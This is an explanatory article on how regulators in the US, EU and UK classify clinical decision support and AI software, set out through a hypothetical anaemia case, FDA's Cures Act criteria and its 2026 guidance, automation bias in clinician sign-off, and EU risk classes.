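# Clinician Sign-Off on AI Output and the Line Between Medical Reference and Diagnosis

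## Reference, decision support, diagnosis and sign-off: the basic terms

Clinician sign-off is the step at which a named doctor, nurse or other health professional approves, edits or rejects a computer program's output before anyone uses it. It matters more now that tools based on artificial intelligence (AI) answer clinicians' medical questions, match guidelines to patients' records and suggest what might be wrong. Regulators, hospitals and software makers often treat this output as reference or support, provided that a clinician reviews it and makes the decision. In the United States, this classification affects whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program. The FDA oversees programs that count as medical devices, which are products the law regulates because of their intended medical purpose, but generally not programs that only help clinicians look things up.

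### One patient, five outputs

A hypothetical 60-year-old sees a family doctor after months of fatigue. A blood test shows low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, so the patient has anaemia. Anaemia has many possible causes, including slow bleeding in the gut, poor absorption of iron, kidney disease and disorders of the bone marrow. The doctor consults software, which might respond in any of five ways.

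A medical reference tool might display a page on the causes of anaemia. The page is the same for every patient, and the doctor has to work out which parts apply to a particular patient.

It might search the record, find the patient's age, small red cells and low iron stores, and bring up the guideline passage for people with those features. FDA's current guidance on such programs, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives a similar example, in which software takes a patient's diagnosis and other details and brings up treatment guidelines for a common condition such as influenza or high blood pressure.

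It might rank possible causes for this patient, with bleeding in the gut at the top, poor absorption of iron below it and kidney disease further down.

The AI output might be a single conclusion, iron-deficiency anaemia from bleeding in the bowel, with a recommendation to refer the patient to a gastroenterologist. FDA gives a similar example of a program that assigns people with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon, for a clinician to review and act on.

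Or it might fill in the referral and send it to the hospital, and the doctor would learn of this from an inbox notice.

| Output | About this patient? | How far it narrows the choice | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page on causes of anaemia | No | Hardly at all | Doctor |
| Guideline passage matched to the record | Yes, through the matching | As far as the guideline's own wording does | Doctor |
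| Ranked list of causes | Yes | Puts the options in order | Doctor |
| Stated diagnosis with recommended referral | Yes | To one answer and one next step | Doctor, by accepting or rejecting it |
| Referral order sent by the software | Yes | Completely | Software, unless the doctor cancels |

The output becomes specific to the patient early, at the guideline match, although the software only selects what to show and writes nothing about the patient. If the selected passage advises urgent referral for everyone over a certain age with iron-deficiency anaemia, showing it beside this record amounts to a recommendation to refer, even though the passage itself is general.

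Directiveness, the degree to which an output steers the doctor towards one course, also varies within a single format. A list that gives bleeding a 95 per cent chance and everything else 1 or 2 per cent steers almost as hard as a stated diagnosis. FDA still distinguishes between offering options and giving a single answer. In the agency's public briefing on its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that support software may inform or influence a decision but may not give a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". They allowed exceptions, including a program that offers one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

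The doctor's position changes most when the software acts by itself. If it only states a diagnosis, nothing happens until the doctor acts, but if it also sends orders, the referral goes ahead unless the doctor stops it. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* places the legal boundary slightly earlier. According to the paper, an AI program that retrieves passages and drafts text for a human to sign is assistive documentation, but one that writes discrete data into the record, or proposes an order ready to execute, looks like a medical device. FDA is less strict about orders, at least of the older kind. It leaves standard order sets from which a clinician chooses outside device regulation if the software meets FDA's other conditions.

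### Reference, support and diagnosis

Reference material is general medical information, such as a guideline or a drug label, that does not state what is wrong with a particular patient. Regulators have mostly left alone the software that delivers it. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) describes a long-standing FDA exception for "library functions", the storing, retrieving and sharing of information that people used to find in textbooks and journals. European guidance similarly exempts software that only stores or communicates information or runs simple searches. These exemptions make the reference label attractive to developers. Thorogood and colleagues report that developers of tools for sharing genetic data tend to resist the word "interpretation" and to describe their products as a bridge to the scientific literature.

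Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations to help with a decision about a patient. The glossary of *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by the US National Academies, counts alerts, reminders, documentation templates and diagnostic support as CDS. It also includes "contextually relevant reference information", so decision support overlaps with medical reference. If the doctor opens the record of the tired 60-year-old and the software responds to the low haemoglobin by opening its anaemia page, the software is providing decision support in the form of reference material.

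A diagnosis is a judgment about which condition a particular patient has, made as a basis for care. The National Academies call it "the explanation of a patient's health problem". They use the term "working diagnosis" for either one candidate or a list of candidates (a differential diagnosis), which the clinician refines as information comes in. By that usage, a ranked list of possible causes is already a working diagnosis. Medical usage therefore groups the list with the single answer, while FDA's guidance tries to distinguish them.

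Diagnosis also takes time. Drawing on decades of work on diagnostic programs, *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes a process in which the clinician takes the patient's history, examines, tests and sometimes tries a treatment to see whether the patient responds. Here, that treatment might be iron tablets. Iron deficiency would only partly explain the anaemia, since the doctor would still have to find the cause of the deficiency. Miller sees this process as a reason to treat the computer as an adjunct to the clinician and not a replacement. It is also a reason to be cautious about any program that states a diagnosis from one reading of a record.

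### Intended use

How a program is regulated depends largely on its intended use, the purpose its maker states or implies. In the United States, Thorogood and colleagues explain, FDA infers that purpose from labels, advertising and other statements, and from the circumstances in which the maker distributes the product. European law also starts from the manufacturer's purpose. In a 2012 case about a device for recording human brain activity, the EU's Court of Justice held that a product is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose, and that use in a healthcare setting is not enough. In a 2017 case about prescribing software, the court paid more attention to what the product did than to how it was advertised.

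A company could therefore sell the same anaemia program as a haematology handbook or as a way to find out why a patient is anaemic, and the sales material might change the program's legal position with no change to the code. Thorogood and colleagues describe regulators' wish to stop makers from escaping regulation simply by avoiding overt medical claims. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law uses intended purpose to separate informing a decision from driving it, while AI's practical influence depends on how people behave. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may still rely on a tool labelled "for information only" to make the decision.

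### Sign-off and automation bias

Sign-off is a recorded act in which a named clinician approves, edits or rejects an AI output before it is used. FDA includes a similar step in several of its examples, where a clinician should make sure that the output is "reviewed, revised, and finalized". Under enforced review, the system keeps the output from the patient and the record until sign-off. For example, a draft referral that waits in the doctor's queue is under enforced review, but a referral that the software sends with a copy to the doctor is not, even if the doctor later ticks a box to acknowledge it.

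The record of a sign-off does not show how much checking went into it. A doctor who rereads the blood results and asks the patient about diet and bleeding before approving a referral leaves the same entry as one who approves it as the last of thirty drafts at the end of the day. The first doctor has done an independent review, which means examining the basis for a recommendation so that the decision does not rest mainly on the software.

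The main threat to such review is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because nothing prompted them to.

A commission error could begin with the program mistaking a years-old kidney test for a current one and stating that kidney disease explains the anaemia. The doctor might well have doubted that explanation without the software, but accepts it, and nobody looks for bleeding.

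For an omission error, suppose the program reads laboratory results but not scanned letters, one of which mentions black stools, a possible sign of bleeding in the gut. Bleeding does not appear in its list of causes. The doctor would normally have asked about it but, without a prompt, does not. If every listed cause is reasonable, a reviewer who checks only the list will find nothing to correct. FDA adds that urgency makes automation bias worse because the user has too little time to consider other information.

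### Why one tool can produce all five outputs

Many of the newer tools use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage, then train it further to follow instructions. It generates an answer piece by piece, based on the user's question, the maker's instructions and any documents that the surrounding software supplies.

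The same model can therefore produce every output in the anaemia example. It can write the general page when asked about the causes of anaemia. If the software also supplies the patient's record and a collection of guidelines, the model can pick out the passage that fits. It can rank the likely causes if asked for them, or state a diagnosis and write the referral if asked for the single most likely cause and a draft letter. To send the order, it needs a connection to the hospital's ordering system, which depends on software permissions. A maker can restrict all these uses, for example by instructing the model to decline questions about individual patients, but the underlying model is still able to answer them. A doctor can also cross from reference to diagnosis mid-conversation by adding a patient's age and blood results to the next question.

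### Diagnostic programs and their regulation before 2016

Researchers were building diagnostic programs by the 1970s. MYCIN, which *Introducing AI to the molecular tumor board* counts among the most important early uses of AI in medicine, held about 500 rules. The physician answered a series of simple questions, and the program listed the bacteria that might be causing an infection, in order of probability. INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh project that began in 1971, tried to cover all of general internal medicine. Its disease profiles listed 85 findings on average, each with one score for how strongly the finding pointed to the disease and another for how often patients with the disease showed it. The team published an evaluation on difficult cases in 1982. By Miller's account, it showed impressive ability but also exposed gaps, such as the program's inability to fully represent the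 order in which symptoms had appeared. A single case took a clinician 60 to 90 minutes.

Its developers came to think that they had chosen the wrong role for it. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that an overambitious model of decision support had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs. In the oracle model, the program takes in the entire case and gives the answer, but few clinicians, as Miller later put it, lose all their diagnostic abilities when a case is hard. The program's successor, Quick Medical Reference, used the same store of knowledge at three levels, all under the name of reference. A doctor could look up the usual findings of a disease as in a textbook, enter a few findings and receive a ranked list, or run a full consultation. Entering fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen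 and a low red-cell measurement produced 135 ranked possibilities, with an infection of the heart at the top.

FDA announced its first draft policy on such software on 25 September 1987. According to Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, the draft exempted several groups of products from registration and the duty to notify the agency before sale. These included software that licensed practitioners made for their own practice, teaching software, and software that left an opportunity for "competent human intervention". FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996) quotes a 1989 draft, under which FDA would not actively oversee stand-alone programs meant "to involve competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs". The draft gave the example of a clinician who could use judgment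 and experience to check and interpret the output.

By the time of that 1996 notice, FDA had begun to doubt its own test. It wrote that software had become so complex that it was increasingly difficult to decide when practitioners could understand a program well enough to know it had made a significant error. The draft still remained FDA's working policy for years. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) explains that the agency withdrew the draft in 2005 because it no longer dealt adequately with the number and variety of medical products that contained software. Congress took up a similar idea in December 2016 in the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded decision support software from the legal definition of a device if it met four tests. One was that the clinician could independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

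## The view that advice a clinician can check is not a medical device

The argument for this view is that software that shows its reasons is much like the advice doctors already take from textbooks and colleagues. Those sources affect patients and are sometimes wrong, but no regulator inspects them first. The doctor is trained to judge the advice and is responsible for acting on it. If a family doctor can see why a program suspects bleeding in the gut, check those reasons against the patient's condition and disagree, the program has informed the practice of medicine, and a device review would mostly delay a useful tool. On this view, review makes sense where the doctor cannot see the reasons and has to trust the answer.

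Congress wrote this view into the 21st Century Cures Act, but supporters of the view have since complained that FDA reads the Act too narrowly. The law firm Covington reports that critics of FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the agency had added conditions with little basis in the Act and so held back new tools.

### The four criteria in the Cures Act

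According to FDA, the 21st Century Cures Act removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. Four are administrative programs for health facilities, wellness software unrelated to disease, electronic patient records, and programs that move, store or display data. The fifth is clinical decision support (CDS), but only if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software that meets them is called non-device CDS.

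Criterion 1 limits the program's inputs. The maker must not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. In practice FDA separates raw data from finished results. Software can use a potassium level from the patient's record or a clinician's written report of an electrocardiogram, but it fails the criterion if it calculates the potassium level from an electrochemical reading or analyses the electrocardiogram tracing itself. Repeated measurements count as a pattern if they are taken close enough together, as with a continuous glucose monitor or hourly oxygen readings. FDA concedes that this is a continuum, and in 2026 it added that vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not form a pattern.

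Under criterion 2, the program must display, analyse or print medical information about the patient or general medical information, such as clinical studies and guidelines. The 2022 guidance limited patient information to the sort that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. Gonzalez and Newberger, two lawyers who advise device companies, complain in their commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that nobody could tell what that covered. FDA now also accepts less commonly discussed information if "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks, clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed papers, support its relevance.

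Under Criterion 3, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. FDA counts anyone licensed, registered or certified to provide care as a professional, including nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors. A program that offers the same recommendations to patients is a device. FDA also reads the criterion as ruling out software that gives a specific diagnosis or instruction, or that replaces or directs the professional's judgment. Software can meet the criterion by listing options, even if it ranks them.

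The view's central idea is in Criterion 4. The maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and must not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

Congress kept regulation in place for software that meets the legal definition of the highest-risk class of device, whatever its other features. It also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to bring an excluded program back under device law, after notice and public comment, by finding that the program would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

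### What changed between 2022 and 2026

FDA took almost six years to finalize its first guidance on the criteria, publishing drafts in 2017 and 2019 and the final version in September 2022. It replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January with a small correction. The four criteria have not changed since 2016. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

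The largest change is for software that gives one answer. In 2022, FDA treated a program as a device if it offered "a single, specific, selected output or solution" instead of a list. Covington points out that developers therefore seemed to need a list of options even when good practice allowed only one. Under the 2026 guidance, a single answer still fails criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA will exercise enforcement discretion, which is a regulator's stated choice not to apply rules that legally cover a product.

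For a developer, the result today is the same as an exemption, since nobody has to submit the product for review. But the legal protection is weaker. Congress excluded non-device CDS from device law, whereas a single-answer program is still a device, and FDA can reverse its decision not to enforce the device requirements for it. Commentators sometimes blur this distinction. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's summary, says single-recommendation software can now count as non-device CDS, which goes further than FDA's wording.

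FDA has also loosened its treatment of risk scores. The 2022 guidance counted any risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, which made the software a device. FDA has dropped that statement and now lists several scores among its examples of enforcement discretion. At a public town hall about the guidance on 11 March 2026, FDA confirmed that enforcement discretion also applies to a program that produces only one risk score, if a single score is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria.

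The agency also moved time pressure from criterion 3 to criterion 4. Critics had objected that Congress put nothing about urgency in the third criterion. The fourth doesn't mention it either, but considering urgency is easier to defend there, because a doctor who must act within minutes may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation, even if it is all on the screen. The reissue of 29 January removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from the earlier pages. Several of FDA's examples still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", and Gonzalez and Newberger agree with Covington that the move makes little practical difference.

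Covington observes that FDA does not define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate" or when a decision is "time-critical". The maker therefore makes the initial judgment, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Similar programs on opposite sides of the line

FDA explains its new policy through pairs of programs that differ in one feature. One program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP, which helps show strain on the heart. FDA applies enforcement discretion to this program. An otherwise identical program that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours remains a device under active oversight.

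Both programs could show the doctor the same reasons, but they differ in whether the doctor has time to consider them. The pair therefore fits the view closely, though it does not provide a usable time threshold. When someone at the town hall asked about the 24-hour example, FDA replied that it fails criterion 4 because the clinician lacks time, but that software warning of harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail. A developer with a three-day prediction would have to argue from the circumstances in which clinicians would use it.

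In another pair, a program uses a radiologist's written findings on a scan to draft a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines. That falls under enforcement discretion. If the program also analyses the scan to produce the findings or make measurements, it is a device, because it fails criterion 1.

A radiologist can check a program's reading of a scan by looking at the scan, probably more easily than a family doctor can check a statistical risk score. If being checkable were enough, some image-reading software would qualify for the exclusion, but the Cures Act does not allow this. FDA's explanation is largely historical, since software that analyses images and signals has counted as a device for many years. The Act kept that boundary and applied the idea of checkable advice only to other software.

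Another FDA variation on the radiology program may matter more for AI. The program would also be a device if nobody could verify that the information behind its diagnostic recommendation came from well-understood and accepted sources. A language model that draws on a supplied guideline seems to avoid this problem. A model that answers from its training text is harder to classify, because that text may include both textbooks and internet forums, and the doctor cannot tell which shaped the answer.

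### What the doctor should be able to see

To satisfy criterion 4, FDA recommends that makers disclose several things in the software or its labelling. A program that suggests causes of anaemia might meet the recommendations like this:

| Recommended disclosure | Possible entry for the anaemia program |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended user and patient population | Helps family doctors assess adults with newly found anaemia; unsuitable for emergencies |
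| Required inputs, how to obtain them, their relevance and the data quality needed | Haemoglobin, red-cell size, iron stores and kidney function, each with a date |
| General method | Matches results to a named guideline, or uses a model trained on past cases |
| Data behind the method | Number, age, sex and ethnicity of the patients, and the clinics they came from |
| Results of validation studies | How often the program listed the true cause, and in which groups it did worse |
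| What is known and unknown about this patient | No kidney test in the past year; program has not read the scanned letters |

The last row could prevent both errors described earlier, the old kidney test mistaken for a new one and the unread letter about black stools. The other rows help the doctor decide how far to trust the program in general, but they do not reveal a mistake about a particular patient.

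The FDA's examples show the level of detail it expects. A program that ranks cancer drugs by results in published studies can qualify as a non-device if it explains how the maker selected the studies, provides the full reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. A similar program for depression treatments does not qualify because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches. A third program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is still a device because the doctor cannot see which inputs it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which factors drove the recommendation.

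These are recommendations, and makers may find another way to enable independent review. FDA has also softened their tone since 2022. It now advises makers to put the information most relevant to the decision first, avoid information overload and describe the method at a level suited to the user. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this on behalf of companies that want to protect proprietary algorithms, because the earlier recommendations seemed almost impossible for them to meet. A doctor with ten minutes will not read a long technical account, but a short one may leave out a fact that would have made the doctor question the advice.

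### The five anaemia outputs under the guidance

FDA has not ruled on the case of the hypothetical patient in the first section, but its examples are similar enough to suggest a likely status for each output.

| Output | Likely status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Page on causes of anaemia | Not a device | Adding conclusions about the patient |
| Guideline passage matched to the record | Non-device CDS | Hiding the guideline or the patient data used in the match |
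| Ranked list of causes | Non-device CDS | Analysing images of the blood, or hiding the basis for the ranking |
| Stated diagnosis with recommended referral | Device, with enforcement discretion only if one answer is clinically appropriate | Strong evidence that rules out other causes |
| Referral order sent by the software | Probably a device under active oversight | Holding the order until the doctor decides |

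FDA's examples of non-device software include tools that provide contextually relevant reference information and tools that match patient records to guidelines.

The ranked list is harder to classify because FDA's examples of acceptable ranked lists cover tests and treatments rather than diagnoses. However, FDA also considers a program that ranks possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality in an image, and faults it only under criteria 1 and 2. This implies that ranking diagnoses does not in itself fail criterion 3, and that the anaemia list should pass if it relies on ordinary laboratory results and explains its order.

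The stated diagnosis, "iron-deficiency anaemia from bleeding in the bowel", does not meet FDA's exception for single diagnoses, which requires the alternatives to be "highly improbable". Low haemoglobin and low iron stores do not make poor absorption highly improbable. The recommended referral could be treated differently. If the relevant guideline advises sending every patient of this age with iron-deficiency anaemia to a gastroenterologist, referral could be the only appropriate next step even while the cause remains uncertain. FDA could therefore regulate the diagnosis but not the referral, even if both appear in the same sentence of output.

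The guidance gives no direct example of an automatic referral. The software does more than recommend, because it makes the choice and carries it out, and FDA considers the level of automation when it applies criterion 4. A program that only sends a referral after the doctor has decided on it would be closer to administrative software. Covington lists AI-generated referral letters among the products that the guidance does not directly address.

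### Can a doctor check a language model's answer?

The guidance hardly mentions AI, although Makary promoted it as an AI measure. The closest FDA has come to an official position on language models is a short answer at the March town hall. Asked how criterion 4 applies to them, Aneesh Deoras of FDA's digital health centre repeated the criterion and said that software using such a model "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. He then referred developers to the disclosure recommendations. Software that uses a language model can therefore qualify for the exemption, but it must pass the same test as a program that looks up drug interactions.

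Many products try to meet that test with citations. Suppose a model tells the family doctor that gut bleeding is the most likely cause of the anaemia and links to a guideline. The doctor can open the guideline, see whether it supports the statement and judge whether it applies to this patient. When a product matches patient details to a guideline, these steps check nearly the whole recommendation, because it consists of little more than those details and the guideline passage.

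A doctor can check less of a ranked list. Each cause may have a sound citation while the order has none, and the doctor would have to weigh the causes again to know whether bleeding belongs at the top. Citations also do not show what the model left out, so a doctor could check ten accurate references about iron deficiency and still not learn of the unread letter. Some sources are also hard to check. If an article is behind a paywall, the doctor can read only the abstract, and FDA's depression example failed partly because the full study reports were missing.

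A deeper difficulty is that "basis" can mean either the evidence that would justify a recommendation or whatever led the software to make it. In an old rule-based program such as MYCIN, these were largely the same, since the rule that produced the answer was also the reason for it, and a physician could read the rule. A language model generates both its answer and its explanation as text, so the explanation may be reasonable and well sourced without describing what produced the answer. Supplying the guideline to the model before it writes brings the explanation closer to what produced the answer but does not guarantee that they match.

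FDA seems to want some of both. It asks for the underlying sources, and it also says that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient. A language model with good citations can satisfy criterion 4 for many questions under the more lenient meaning, but it is doubtful that any current model could satisfy it for a diagnosis under the stricter one. The lenient meaning fits the view better, because the view is based on comparing software to a colleague. Doctors judge a colleague's advice by the reasons given, without knowing what goes on in the colleague's brain. But a colleague can usually say which parts of the record they have read. A model's statement that it has considered the whole record is more generated text, and a clinician cannot check which documents the model received unless the surrounding software logs them separately.

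Testing can show how often a product's citations support its answers, but a maker of non-device clinical decision support software does not have to submit such tests to FDA before selling it.

### The intention to enable review, and review itself

Criterion 4 depends on what a product is intended to do, so a product can meet it on the first day of sale and continue to meet it even if no doctor ever opens a source.

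FDA has no standard way to determine whether professionals can review a recommendation independently. At the town hall, a questioner asked what evidence from usability testing would show this and whether FDA recommended any framework. FDA answered that it had no specific recommendations, though it might request such evidence if it doubted that a product met the criterion. Even good usability results would show only that doctors can review the output. Neither the statute nor the guidance requires anyone to measure whether they actually do so when they are busy.

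FDA comes nearest to requiring a check with the phrase "reviewed, revised, and finalized", which it uses in its examples of a treatment plan, a radiology summary and a list of possible diagnoses. In two of the three examples, FDA writes that the output "should be" treated this way, and it explains in the introduction to the guidance that "should" means recommended, not required. FDA does not ask the maker to hold the draft back until someone has read it, or to record what the reader changed. Unless FDA objected to its level of automation, a product with an "accept all" button could fit the description as well as one that makes the doctor confirm the key blood results first.

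Defenders of the exclusion reasonably reply that device law governs products, while other institutions govern the people who use them. A doctor who follows a textbook without thinking answers to a licensing board or a court, and nobody concludes that the textbook needed FDA approval. This argument works well for a reference page but is less convincing for interactive software, because the maker designs the conditions of the review. The maker decides whether the sources appear beside the recommendation or three clicks away, and whether the program shows its answer before the doctor has formed an opinion. These product features affect how much the doctor checks.

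FDA acknowledges part of this when it cites automation bias as a reason to consider urgency and the level of automation. Cooley objects that the agency supports its concern with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute, written before smartphones were widespread, and that physicians routinely make critical decisions under time pressure. The criticism of the citation is fair, but it does not show that the concern is mistaken, and doctors' experience of deciding quickly is not evidence that they check software well when they do. Gonzalez and Newberger, whose clients stand to gain from lighter regulation, still ask whether FDA has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. A doctor may find the stated reasons for such a score sensible, but only a study of many patients would show that the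 score is wrong too often.

### The federal disclosure rule that ends in December 2026

Until now, US hospitals have had another source of information about how decision support works. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for health record software that provides it. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians use certified products.

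ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalized in December 2023, requires certified software that offers a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes". These cover who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, the data behind it, its known risks, how well it performs and how the developer maintains it. The press often calls these disclosures model cards. The rule's definition of predictive tools covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, recommendation or analysis, which is broad enough to include a language model. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) stresses that the definition does not depend on risk or intended use. According to HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023), the requirements do not apply to Infobuttons, links in a patient's record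 that open relevant reference material.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, abolishes the model cards, as ONC had proposed. It appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. ONC had also proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes 14 and revises seven others. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also lose the duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools under the programme. The model cards and this duty both end on 28 December 2026.

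According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC justified the removal on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules. A large majority of public comments opposed it. Some commenters argued that low use at the bedside proved little, because the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and monitor software.

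ONC's first reason raises a problem for the view that checkable advice needs no device review. If clinicians seldom open explanations available in the record, the fact that they could review a recommendation is weak evidence that they did. However, the cards described tools in general, and a doctor might still look at the reasons given for one patient's result.

ONC's appeal to FDA also leaves a gap. FDA does not review non-device CDS before sale, because Congress excluded it on the assumption that clinicians can examine its basis. From 28 December, the certification programme will no longer require developers to disclose much of the information that would help clinicians examine that basis. FDA still recommends disclosures to makers who want to keep their products outside device regulation. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask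 for them again whenever the vendor updates the model.

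## The view that function and risk decide, whoever reviews the output

Doctors may trust a program's advice without checking it, even when they could. For this reason, some people want regulators to look at what the software does and what happens to the patient if it is wrong. Before selling a program, its maker knows what it does and can estimate the harm an error would cause. The maker cannot know how tired the doctor will be or how many other outputs will be waiting for review, so its intention that a clinician review the output is a poor reason to leave the program unregulated.

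Software errors also repeat. A family doctor who forgets to ask about bleeding makes that mistake with one patient, but a program that treats old kidney test results as current may do so in every practice that uses it, and each doctor will see only an occasional odd result.

Under this view, a regulator can still take clinician review into account when it estimates risk, since a doctor who catches errors lowers the chance of harm. Proponents object to the Cures Act because it uses the possibility of review to decide whether a regulator examines the product at all.

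### Software under the EU's Medical Device Regulation

European law comes closest to putting this view into practice. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together the national authorities, explains how to apply that definition in MDCG 2019-11, guidance it published in October 2019 and revised in June 2025.

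A maker checks whether its software does more with data than store, archive, transmit or simply search it, whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients, and whether its purpose is medical. Software that meets all three conditions is a device. Looking up a record or a library entry counts as simple search, but picking out medical findings in a patient's record does not. The MDCG also treats decision support software as a device when it combines medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment.

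Rule 11 of the Regulation then sets the risk class. Software that provides information used to make diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other device software is in Class I. Makers of most Class I software declare compliance themselves, but an independent organisation called a notified body must assess software in Class IIa or above.

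Rule 11 assumes that someone other than the software makes the decision. In the United States, a clinician's ability to review the basis for a recommendation helps exclude the software from device law. In the EU, the software's class depends on how much harm the clinician's decision could cause.

The MDCG interprets the rule using two factors, the importance of the information to the decision and the seriousness of the patient's situation. Software that diagnoses or treats is in Class III if the situation is critical, IIb if it is serious and IIa otherwise. Software that only informs a decision is in Class IIa in every situation. The 2019 guidance put a program that reads scans to guide treatment of acute stroke in Class III, and one that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA gene mutation in Class IIa. FDA, by contrast, can leave a program that ranks cancer drugs outside device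 law if the program shows its sources.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Regulation, after years of complaints from manufacturers about cost and delay. The proposal would rewrite Rule 11 so that more software could fall into the lower risk classes. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change, and the 2017 wording applies until they adopt a new one.

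### The United Kingdom and consultation summaries

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain under 2002 regulations, which derive from older EU directives and contain no equivalent of Rule 11. Some software that would need a notified body in the EU can therefore be Class I in Britain. The MHRA has long planned to move riskier software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

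The MHRA's guidance on decision support falls between the American and European positions. A program may fall outside device law if it only gives information to a professional who relies on their own knowledge. It may be a device if it calculates or interprets something and the professional does not look at the underlying data. The MHRA therefore gives some weight to whether the professional reviews that data, rather than the software's stated reasons.

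AI that listens to consultations is a hard case, because its makers usually sell it as a way to save typing. In guidance issued in April 2025, NHS England distinguished plain transcription from generative AI that also summarises the consultation, and considered the latter likely to qualify as a medical device. On this view, the distinction makes sense because summarising involves choosing what to include. If the tired 60-year-old mentions black stools and the summary omits them, the next doctor to read the record may never think of bleeding.

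### FDA's two axes

The United States has no equivalent of Rule 11 for decision support, but FDA has begun to consider something similar for generative AI. It outlined the proposal in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026. FDA asked for early comments on the paper, did not change its policy, and left open whether it has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas.

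FDA would place each function of a product on two axes. One describes its activity, in four positions:

| Activity | What the function does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information without urging a course | Risk score for a future cardiovascular event |
| Informational, action-directing | Pushes the user towards a particular step | Strongly worded advice to seek emergency care |
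| Action-taking, clinician-supervised | Takes a clinical step under a professional's supervision | Starting a set of orders that a clinician oversees |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Takes the step alone | Prescribing antibiotics without a clinician |

The other axis is how severe the consequences could be if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives several of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain, or on how to adjust a daily insulin dose, ranks high, even though the software only provides information in each case. Severity also varies among functions that take action. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical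 Devices* (2026) explains that prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

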